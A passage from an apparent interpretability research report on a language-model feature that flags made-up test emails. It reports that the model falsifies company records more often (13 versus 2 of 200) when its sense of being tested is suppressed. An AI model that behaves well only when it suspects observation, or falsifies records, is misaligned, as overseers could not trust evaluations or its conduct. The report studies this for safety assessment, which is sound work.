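| Other languages, pictures | not tested | not tested |

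The claim can cover emails in English and German. It can't cover long records of work, where the feature misses most made-up cases.

For comparison, the researcher looks for the best matching feature in each of 20 networks with random weights, and all 20 do worse than feature 31,077 on new emails. A rule based only on the email's length has a balanced accuracy of 0.62, against 0.91 for the feature. Four of five newly trained autoencoders contain a feature with similar hit and false-alarm rates. However, a linear probe trained on 1,000 marked emails would make a better alarm for made-up emails than the feature, because it has a hit rate of 95 percent and a false-alarm rate of 3 percent.

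The last experiment tests whether the model uses the feature. The researcher writes 200 new emails, half in each language, that give the model a chance to falsify a company record. The researcher then sets the feature to the value it usually has on realistic emails and leaves the autoencoder's error in place. The 20 control features are active about as often and as strongly as the tested feature.

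| Condition | Model writes that it may be in a test | Model falsifies the record |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 120 of 200 | 2 of 200 |
| Feature 31,077 set to its usual value on realistic emails | 72 of 200 | 13 of 200 |
| Control features, edited one at a time | 111 to 126 of 200 | 0 to 4 of 200 |

The edit doesn't affect how well the model does ordinary tasks. In the reverse experiment, the researcher takes 200 realistic emails and raises the feature to the value it usually has on made-up emails. The model then voices suspicion about 31 of the 200, up from 6.

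The evidence in this file supports, at most, the claim that in English and German workplace emails like those tested, feature 31,077 responds to signs that a situation is made up, and its activity makes the model more likely to write that it is being tested and less likely to falsify a record. A safety argument can use this claim to explain why 2 falsified records in 200 is probably too low an estimate for situations that look real. It can't use 13 in 200 as the estimate instead, because the edit removed only one cue and the model still expressed suspicion about 72 of the emails. The argument also can't use the feature's inactivity to show that the model took a situation to be real, because the feature was inactive on 29 of the 40 realistic tests that the model had identified as possible tests.
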